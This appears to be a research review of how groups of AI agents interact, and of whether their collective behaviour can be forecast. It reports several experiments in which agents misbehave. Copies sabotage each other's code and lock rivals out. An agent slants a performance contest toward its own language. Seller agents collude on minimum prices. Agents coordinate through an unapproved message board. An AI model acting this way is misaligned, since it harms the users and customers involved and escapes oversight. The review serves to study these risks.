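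Researchers could test for chaos directly by training the same group of agents twice, with identical random numbers but one weight changed very slightly, and measuring how quickly the agents' behaviour diverged. Training a single network can also amplify small differences, so they would need to run the same comparison on an agent whose co-players never learn. If behaviour diverged much faster when all the agents learn, the interaction would be responsible. They should also compare broader outcomes, such as whether the agents cooperate and how many points they earn in total, because two runs might differ in almost every move and still match on these outcomes.

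## What do groups of language models do that tests of one model miss?

Interaction effects can also arise among agents that have stopped learning. Most experiments with groups of language models put several separately trained models in one environment. The models' weights stay fixed, so their behaviour changes only in response to what they read, such as messages, prices or a record of earlier rounds.

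These experiments can show that tests of one model miss something, but they can't show what the models would have learned by training together. Joint training might have taught them to avoid the failures described here, or to exploit each other more skilfully. But the experiments resemble the way many AI agents will meet in practice. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents acting for different people may never have trained together.

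Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict is when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, for example between sellers who should be competing. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

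| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, which leads to mistakes, deception or conflict |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections changes the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choice of which agents to keep, favours bad behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other create feedback loops |
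| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would help them all |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups make new kinds of attack possible and have new weaknesses |

Much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments the company ran on its own Claude models. Anthropic sells these models and chose the tests, so comparisons that favour its newest ones need independent confirmation, though it had less to gain from reporting the failures.

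### Same goal, poor teamwork

To study miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which in their scenarios meant moving right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, which meant moving left. When they put the two copies on the same road, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while two copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Testing either specialised copy only among drivers who followed the same rules would not have revealed the problem.

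Teams can also fail because they don't combine what their members know. Suppose four people have to choose between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three points in A's favour, and each also knows a different point in B's favour. Each sees three points for A and one for B, but together they know four for B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 problems of this kind, about hiring, investment and buying property. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, had a majority for the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17–36% of the time. If four agents voted at random, at least three would pick the better option 31% of the time, so most of the models did about as badly as chance or worse. Anthropic compares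 this with research on human groups, whose members often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't insist on it once the others seem to agree.

Trusting teammates more would help with hidden profiles, but it would make agents easier to deceive. In another experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by comparing them. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, another Claude line, fell to 62%. The agents were not warned that a scout might be unreliable, but an agent that met a dishonest stranger online would not be warned either.

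Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent could propose changes to the shared code, and the group had to merge them. Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents made 876 and 980 proposals respectively but merged few of them, often because the proposals conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, and neither assigning roles nor appointing one agent as chief executive made much difference.

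### Thirty agents, one idea

In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and each had to name its working copy of the code. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in separate runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Agents built on the same model and given the same information tend to make the same choice, even when it is a mistake. In a group of 30 agents that each have a 10% chance of making a certain error, the chance that more than half of them make it is about 4 in a billion if they err independently, but 10% if they always choose alike. A test of one agent gives the same error rate in both cases, so it can't distinguish a system where a few agents err at a time from one where all of them occasionally err at once.

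In one experiment, the agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking more often makes sense for an agent waiting in a queue, but it lengthens the queue for everyone, which gives all the agents a reason to ask even more often. The agents' similarity made this destabilising feedback loop worse because they all responded to the shortage in the same way.

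Similarity could in theory help agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument by some decision theorists that a player in the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with an opponent who thinks exactly as it does, because the opponent will make the same choice. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, the agents could talk to each other and still all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

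The agents that chose the same name may have done so independently. A tester could have predicted much of the overlap by running one agent alone 30 times and counting how often its answers matched. Ordinary tests miss this overlap because they score each answer separately. Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and come from different companies.

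### How a group acquires a preference

In other experiments, the group develops a preference that the agents don't show at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could remember its last five interactions but wasn't told it belonged to a larger group.

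The groups soon agreed on one letter. With ten letters to choose from, groups built from three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. The groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when the models had shown no preference at first.

The researchers traced this bias in Llama 3.1 70B, with Q and M as the only choices. Agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half. They chose it 48.7% of the time after one interaction and 56.3% after two. Much of the difference came from agents that had failed to match their partner both times. Those that had played M and then Q returned to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. These figures would be equal if the model treated the two letters alike. As the game went on, agents met partners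 that already favoured M, which strengthened the bias.

The individual model therefore had the bias, but showed it only after particular histories. A tester could find it in one agent by giving that agent the histories it would have in a group. But the tester would need to know which histories to try, and with more than two letters there are soon too many to check.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents that always used the other letter were needed to overturn an established convention. The share ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

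Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models could be reproducing similar experiments from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that this contamination is an important problem for such studies, but denies that it explains the original study's main results. Knowing about naming games might help a model reach agreement, but it wouldn't obviously make M more popular than Q.

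A later study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), found that interaction could strengthen a model's existing bias, override it, or create a new one, and that the effect did not simply grow with the number of agents. Above a critical size, the groups behaved as a deterministic formula predicted. Large groups may therefore be easier to predict than small ones, at least in a simple coordination game.

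*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses a formula from the physics of magnets, the Curie–Weiss model, to describe agents that are drawn towards the majority's opinion. Let m be the share of the group that holds opinion A minus the share that holds opinion B. In the model's standard form, an agent that reconsiders its opinion chooses A with probability

(1 + tanh(βm + h)) / 2

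where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is the pull of the majority, and h is the agent's own preference for A.

Suppose β = 1.5 and h = −0.1. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A 45% of the time, a slight preference for B. But if more than about 60% of a large group starts with opinion A, support for A grows to about 90% and stays there. The group can settle on an opinion that most of its members would reject on their own, but only if their own preference is weak. With the same β, no majority for A could last if agents in an evenly divided group chose A less than about 40% of the time.

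The researchers measured the pull of the majority (β) and the agents' own preference (h) for three models in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the pull of the majority was about the same or slightly stronger, and the agents' own preference tended to be weaker. Larger groups are therefore probably at least as likely as smaller ones to get stuck on an opinion their members don't favour.

### Incompatible instructions

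In an experiment on conflict, Anthropic had three copies of the same model rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies had any information about the others. An agent tested alone would have done the rewrite, but here each copy's progress undid the others' work. All the models soon treated the interference as deliberate, and began to sabotage their rivals and protect their own versions.

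Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model, for up to four hours, and sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when time ran out |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Truces typically began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then often apologised, undid what they had done to each other, and asked a human to decide.

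In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter with a contest to see which language made the program run best. The losers kept their promise to accept the result, which solved the problem of commitment and trust, but they gave up what their users had asked for. The contest also wasn't entirely fair, because the agent using the language Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

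The experiment bears on Ngo's doubts about the danger of poor coordination between aligned AIs. It is a small example of how trouble could begin, because every agent was trying to follow its instructions, but it isn't a clear one, because an agent that sabotages other people's work is not well aligned. Mythos 5's results also suggest that a model can learn to stop such a conflict.

Anthropic concludes that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model more cooperative. Its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and a more capable agent can use force sooner. In the game-building experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided sharing files. But Mythos 5 did best at reaching truces, pooling hidden facts and spotting the lying scout, which suggests that capability and cooperation often go together. Because these results all come from one company's models,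 they can't separate the effect of greater capability from the effect of changes in how Anthropic trained its newer models.

### Sellers that avoid a price war

Agents can also cooperate too well, as when they collude. Anthropic put three to eight sellers in a market where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. The products were identical and customers bought from the cheapest seller, a setup known as Bertrand competition. If the sellers compete, each undercuts the others until the price is close to cost.

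Cooperation should become harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of 1 per round, so that each earns 1/n. A seller that undercuts the rest by a penny earns almost 1 in that round. If the others respond by selling at cost forever, it earns nothing afterwards. With these payoffs, the formula for grim trigger requires the chance of another round to be at least

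(1 − 1/n) / (1 − 0) = 1 − 1/n

This is 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight.

When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that a price war would cost them all their profit, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied took much longer to collude because they had to learn everything by trial and error, whereas the language models had already been trained on text about price wars.

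The agents also matched each other's prices to the penny when they shared only a public price list. Anthropic calls this collusion, and it may be, but copies of one model that see the same list might also set the same price without agreeing to. Customers pay too much in either case, but giving each seller a different model would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Selection without training

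People can also change how a group of agents behaves by keeping the successful ones and replacing the rest. This selects for the successful agents' instructions, even if no model's weights change.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played a game of 12 rounds. In each round, a donor decided how much to give a recipient, who received double that amount. The two never met again, but the donor could see what the recipient had recently given to others, so someone else might repay a donor's generosity. After each game, the six highest-scoring agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

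The agents could have finished with an average of 30,720 units each. If everyone had always given everything, half the agents would have held 30 units each after the first round and the other half nothing. The 30 units would have doubled in each of the other 11 rounds, so half the agents would have finished with 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units each and the other half with nothing.

Vallinder and Hughes compared how donations changed over generations in groups of three models, all now old. Donations rose in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and kept falling in groups of GPT-4o. Groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little overall improvement, and in several runs cooperation grew and then collapsed. When donors could also spend resources to punish a recipient, Claude's groups did even better, but Gemini's did much worse because they punished in 14% of encounters.

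Even groups of the same model could end up behaving very differently. Claude agents learned to cooperate in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation never develops if initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish this, but it would be similar to the way the learners' final convention depended on a tiny difference at the start.

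Their experiment also can't show how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so donations might have risen even if the survivors had been picked at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison that addresses this problem. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. One market fined them for wrong answers. Another charged them for every token (roughly, each piece of a word) they wrote. New agents replaced those that ran out of money, using altered copies of a successful agent's instructions. In a third, neutral condition, agents were replaced at random.

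| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310, 383 |

No agent knew how its market worked or whether its answers were right, so none could have planned to exploit the rules. The market that charged for tokens neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Selection for one trait also changed another, as in González-Forero's model of brain evolution.

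In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions may have caused about half of the 57-point gain in the market with fines. Pilgrim and colleagues removed almost all interaction between the agents, so their result is evidence about selection and not about how agents influence each other.

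Newer models give mixed results on cooperation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models code strategies for social dilemmas, telling them to be selfish in some and to serve the group in others. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate, and the users as a whole did badly.

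The payoffs explain part of this. In one of the games, each player either keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all players. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 2/4 = 0.5 units from its own unit, so it loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back 2/64 ≈ 0.03 and loses 0.97. Each contribution benefits the group by the same amount in both cases, but players in the larger group have a stronger reason not to contribute.

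*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where a player can retaliate against the one opponent who defected. Four recent models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. In simulated populations of 12, cooperative strategies won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, but their success was fragile. In the most cooperative case, a version of GPT-5.4 Mini, cooperators took over in 70% of runs, but in only 42% when a tenth of all moves were reversed at random. Which company made a model mattered more than whether the model was new or old.

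### Abilities that belong to the group

Groups can also do things that their members don't do alone. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated through a message board that nobody had approved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects so that the flaws could be fixed. For comparison, separate agents searched assigned parts of the same projects without contact with each other. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21.

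That difference exaggerates the benefit of working together. The group wrote about four times as much text as the separate agents, and about half the flaws it found were in places the separate agents had not been told to search. In the areas both searched, they found a similar number of flaws for the amount of text they wrote. But the group's agents also built their own tools and began to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Of the 266 flaws the group found, the separate agents found only 12.

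## How far can interaction effects be forecast?

The surest way to find out how a group of agents will behave is to run them together. Developers can't always do that before deployment, because some of the agents may belong to other companies or may not exist yet. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast group behaviour from measurements of pairs, tests with unfamiliar co-players, statistical trends and simulations.

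Some things about a group are much easier to forecast than others. Before the hide-and-seek experiment, a forecaster might have predicted the hiders' average score over the last thousand games or, more carefully, a range that should contain this average in nine out of ten training runs. Predicting a particular event, such as the discovery of box surfing, would have been harder.

### Measuring every pairing

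Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses a simulator to turn a complicated situation into a small payoff table. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, trace the method back more than twenty years and list uses in auctions, markets, recreational games and cyber-security. For a two-player game, it works like this:

1. The researchers list the policies that players might use.
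2. A simulator plays every pair of policies against each other many times.
3. The average results go into a payoff table.
4. The researchers compute the table's equilibria, which are the mixtures of policies that should persist.

Suppose the simulator gives these win rates for the policy on the left, in per cent:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
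| **B** | 40 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| **C** | 60 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| **D** | 70 | 70 | 70 | 50 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of games. If these are the only policies and a third of the players use each, every policy wins (50 + 60 + 40)/3 = 50% of its games, and nobody gains by switching. If half the players used A and a quarter each used B and C, C would win 52.5% of its games and attract more players. The forecast is therefore that a third of the players will use each policy.

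Suppose someone invents a new policy, D, that does better than A, B and C against every possible opponent, including D itself. The only equilibrium is then for everyone to use D. The forecast share of players using A falls from a third to zero, although every earlier measurement was correct. If each policy's share grew in proportion to its win rate, D would go from 1% of the players to more than half in 14 generations.

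The forecast covers only the policies on the list, and agents that learn keep adding new ones. The measurements can also require many games. After 100 games, a win rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the circle above could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 games per pair. Ten policies can form 55 pairings in a two-player game but 24,310 line-ups in an eight-player game.

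### Does the equilibrium come true?

Even a complete table doesn't show whether players will reach an equilibrium, or which one, since learners can behave chaotically or settle on a convention by chance. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) tests whether releasing another language model could manipulate a regulated market, a real counterpart to the example of policy D. It uses the results of economic games between 13 models to compute the equilibrium for each set of available models. Where there are several equilibria, it averages the regulator's results over them. This average may not match any possible outcome. If one equilibrium is worth 0 to the regulator and the other 100, the average is 50, though neither equilibrium gives that result.

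*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) compared the behavior of language models in two standard games with the games' equilibria. In one, Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. At equilibrium each makes 4 units and earns 16, but each would earn 18 if both made only 3. The models did not converge to equilibrium in either game. They tended to cooperate if the prompt covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum, and their written reasoning often included appeals to fairness.

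This counts against using a single round's equilibrium as a forecast. It is less of a problem for empirical game analysis, which can include a fair-minded policy in the table and measure its performance. But the models' behaviour also depended on the prompt, so a table measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

### Tests with unfamiliar co-players

Another approach is to test agents with co-players they have never met and treat the results as a sample of how the agents will behave after deployment. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a set of such tests in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). They give the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority.

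Melting Pot separates the rules and layout of a simulated world, which it calls the substrate, from the background population, the other agents who live there. Agents may train in the substrate as much as their designers like, but they meet the background population only in the test. Leibo and colleagues made about 85 tests from 21 substrates. There are three kinds:

| Test | Who is in the world | What the test measures |
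|---|---|---|
| Visitor | A few of the tested agents among many strangers | Whether they can follow other agents' conventions |
| Resident | Mostly tested agents, with a few strangers | Whether their way of life survives newcomers |
| Universalization | Copies of a single tested agent | What happens if everyone behaves like that agent |

The researchers tried three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version and a "prosocial" version in which the agents shared their rewards. Training scores often predicted test scores poorly. In a stag hunt, where cooperation brings a high reward but is risky with an unreliable partner, two of the prosocial versions did about as well in training as the ordinary ones. In the tests they scored closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

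Shared rewards can help in some games. In Clean Up, where berries grow only if someone cleans a river, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random. In another game, one algorithm did well in training but badly when copies of a single agent filled every role, because its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

The tests can also measure how agents affect others. Leibo and colleagues recorded the background population's rewards, which were higher on average when the visitors were prosocial. A developer could use the same measure to look for agents that do well by making others do worse.

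### The Concordia contest

Researchers ran a similar test for language models as a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the agents that 25 teams submitted. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote the code around it, which could add a memory or do calculations. The agents had to cooperate in situations described in text: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

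Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 hidden ones with unfamiliar co-players. The agents' average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents scored significantly higher than a baseline called the "rational agent". Average scores varied widely between scenarios, approaching 0.9 in one.

Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher during practice, so practice scores did not reliably predict success with new partners in new situations. The participants may have tuned their agents to the public scenarios. The scores are weak evidence about current agents, however, because the model sometimes failed to produce relevant output and much stronger models are now available.

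Before the contest began, the organisers also labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it would require. Labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in an agent's expected score. Statistical models that used these labels, the type of situation and the agent's role predicted scores significantly better than a constant guess. The organisers could therefore forecast roughly where agents would struggle, even though the practice scores overestimated how well they would do.

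### Predicting a team's success

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for an equation that would predict how well a team of language models does its work. They ran 260 configurations, which combined nine models, six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work:

- a single agent
- independent agents whose answers are simply put together
- a centralised team with one agent in charge
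- a decentralised team whose members debate
- a hybrid, with an agent in charge and some direct contact between the others

Using a team instead of a single agent had almost no effect on average (−0.3%), but the effect on particular tasks was often large. On financial analysis, a centralised team did 80.8% better than a single agent because its members could study different documents at the same time. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, independent agents did 70% worse.

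The equation predicts the share of tasks a team completes from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's score on the task, and measures of how the team coordinates, such as how many messages it sends. It explained 37.3% of the variance in success on configurations that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it. Its typical error was therefore only about a fifth smaller than the error from guessing the average every time. Using a different measure of the model's ability raised the variance explained to 41.3%.

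Most of this accuracy comes from the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. A four-parameter equation using only these inputs explained 36.0% of the variance. The full 20-parameter equation explained only 1.3 percentage points more, and its result had a standard deviation of 17 points across different splits of the data. The measures of interaction therefore did little to improve the forecast.

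Kim and colleagues had more success in predicting which kind of organisation would work best. The equation picked the right one for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a forecast based on ability alone. But they also tested it on three newer models doing web research, with these results (per cent of tasks completed):

| Organisation | Forecast for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
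|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| Independent | 41 | 35 | 40 | 36 |
| Centralised | 48 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Decentralised | 50 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Hybrid | 56 | 39 | 44 | 40 |

The forecast is the same for all three models because they have the same general ability score, which is slightly higher than that of any model used to fit the equation. It wrongly ranked the hybrid first for all three. The average error was 7.7 percentage points, whereas the 15 actual results differ from their own average by only 4.6 points. The equation forecast the centralised teams well, but its ranking failed for models only slightly outside the range of the original data.

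Other regularities concern how much text agents process. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents developed web applications, and teams of about eight processed the least text per agent.

None of these equations predicts conduct. The sellers that fixed prices in Anthropic's simulated market did very well at their task of maximising profit, so a forecast of task success would not have revealed the price-fixing.

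### Scaling laws for self-play

Predictions of strength are more accurate for agents trained by self-play, at least within one family of agents. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained agents of many sizes on the board games Connect Four and Pentago, using AlphaZero, a method that combines self-play with search. They described each agent's strength by a single number, γ. The expected score of agent 1 against agent 2, counting a draw as half a win, is

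γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

With enough training, γ grew in proportion to N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago, where N is the number of parameters in the network. For networks of the best size for a given amount of training computation, C, it grew in proportion to C^0.55 in both games. In Connect Four, the stronger agent can therefore expect these scores:

| Advantage over the opponent | Larger network | More training computation |
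|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 65% | 59% |
| 10 times | 88% | 78% |
| 100 times | 98% | 93% |

The pattern held over a wide range of sizes and broke down only as the agents approached perfect play. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes the same kind of relationship in the board game Hex and in historical chess and Go programs. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the approach to agents trained alone by comparing their results as if they had played each other. Smooth improvement with computation can therefore also occur without competition.

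Extrapolating from smaller networks to predict the strength of larger ones can fail. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), agents' strength at checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, rose with network size at first and then abruptly fell, so extending the curve from the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted further improvement. The agents had not reached perfect play, because Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger. Neumann and Gros found that games of checkers and Oware converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The larger networks got better at judging these positions and worse at judging early ones, which matter more.

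A single number for strength also can't represent policies that beat one another in a circle. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 60% of the time. The formula then makes A 1.5 times as strong as B and 2.25 times as strong as C, so A should beat C 69% of the time. In the earlier example, A beat C only 40% of the time. KataGo's losses to an adversary that amateurs can beat are a real example. Scaling laws can predict how an agent will do against others trained the same way, but they don't predict losses to an opponent like that.

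### Following opinions through a group

The most convincing test from 2026, *Physics of Agents*, forecasts behaviour instead of scores. It has language models hold one of two opinions and influence their neighbours in a network. It then fits a rule from statistical physics, similar to the magnet model of conformity, that predicts each agent's next opinion from the current ones.

The paper's scoring gives rare changes of opinion the same weight as the common case of no change, and guessing scores about 50. Across four models, the rule scored between 75 and 86 when predicting one step ahead, and between 61 and 77 when predicting the whole run from only the starting opinions. A rule that ignored the agents' influence on each other scored close to chance for three of the four models, so interaction mattered.

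The rule also worked on questions and networks that were not used to fit it. On new questions it scored 80 to 82 when predicting one step ahead and 67 to 70 over whole runs. This is good evidence that some interaction effects are predictable, and that forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons. But choosing between two opinions is much simpler than working in a market or on a software project, where agents can invent new actions.

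High one-step accuracy can be misleading. If agents change their minds in only 5% of steps, a forecaster who always predicts no change is right 95% of the time but misses every shift in the group. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) recommends testing one-step predictions and group outcomes separately. Researchers should also decide in advance what they will predict, how far ahead, and how much error they will accept, then compare their forecasts with simple rules such as always predicting no change.

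### What must a simulation match?

Developers can also put the agents into a simulated version of the world in which they will work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names two obstacles that long held back simulations of social behaviour: the cost of computing, and the difficulty of checking whether the simulated behaviour was realistic. The second is less serious when the real population consists of AI agents, because the simulation can use the same models. But the experiments so far suggest that the developer has to match much more than the models:

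| Feature of the real population | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Mix of models and instructions | Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and agents trained on different driving rules blocked each other |
| Number of agents | In a larger group, a player may get back less of what it contributes |
| Contacts and information | Sellers matched each other's prices when they could see a shared list |
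| Past experience | Agents in the naming game favoured one letter only after certain histories |
| Limits and penalties | Agents flooded a system with requests when its capacity was short |

A developer will know some of these features but have to guess others, such as the instructions that strangers give their agents. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) tests a forecaster under a realistic version of this difficulty. The forecaster is trained on a tournament in which the models vary but the surrounding code stays the same. It is then tested on predicting the decisions of agents built at a hackathon, which share one model but have different prompts and code, given data from between 0 and 16 of their games.

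The pattern of contact among agents is particularly easy to get wrong, because researchers often fix it in advance. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether the outcome of free interaction depends more on the particular agents or on the network they form. If the network matters more, a simulation with the wrong contacts could be badly misleading even if it uses the right models.

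A simulation can also give the right overall result for the wrong reason. Suppose simulated drivers choose between two roads at random, while real drivers follow a navigation service, and the traffic on each road happens to match. The simulation would fail if the service changed its advice. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers should test the assumed mechanisms as well as the overall results. Where the population includes people, researchers must also check the simulated people against real ones. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns that many commercial audience simulators do little to calibrate their predictions or measure their uncertainty.

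An inaccurate simulation may still be good enough to choose between designs. In *Ready from Day 1* (2026), several forecasting methods had errors of different sizes in simulation and on real data, but the methods that did best in simulation also did best on real data. Similarly, a developer might learn from a simulation which of two payment rules leads to less collusion without learning how much collusion to expect. This use of simulation would need its own test, because rankings can also change, as they did for Kim and colleagues' newer models.

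### When agents keep learning

If the agents continue to learn after deployment, a simulation with frozen copies is accurate only until their behaviour changes. Simulating the learning as well is a partial remedy. In empirical game analysis, for example, researchers can use learning rules instead of fixed policies as the strategies, and record the payoffs after the agents have adapted to each other. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) pairs pricing strategies from many starting states and measures the results after they have settled.

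A simulation can forecast how agents will interact only if the simulated agents learn from the same kind of experience as the real ones. A pricing program in a simulation may never encounter a customer who complains, a competitor that goes bankrupt or a new product. The developer would also have to rerun the simulation whenever another company changed how its agents learn.

Learning can turn out differently each time, so one simulated run is not enough for a forecast. If a developer runs the training 20 times with different random seeds and cooperation collapses in three runs, the best estimate of the risk is 15%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. More runs would narrow that range, but they would not correct a mistake that all the runs share.

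### Rare events

Forecasting rare events takes far more runs. If an accident happens in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing none in 300 simulated runs, so 300 runs without an accident don't rule out that rate. At the same rate, a million real interactions would produce about 10,000 accidents.

Simulated worlds with saved states could make it easier to estimate the risk of disaster. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which several players build civilisations. The benchmark's developers can save and replay games. Starting many runs from the same dangerous moment would show how often it leads to disaster, whereas the real world provides only one outcome. The paper suggests extending the method to simulated epidemics, which would provide many rare events to predict, and to questions about what would happen under different conditions.

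A developer can count only the events it has thought to look for, so nobody could have estimated the probability of box surfing before someone noticed it was possible. People or other AI systems can search the records of simulated runs for anything strange, but behaviour that never occurs in the simulation will still come as a surprise.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by updating their predictions after deployment. The opinion model was more accurate one step ahead than over whole runs, and a developer who watches the real agents can start each new forecast from their latest behavior. This should work for slow changes, such as prices that rise over several months, if the developer can step in. It offers much less protection when the agents can do serious damage between observations.
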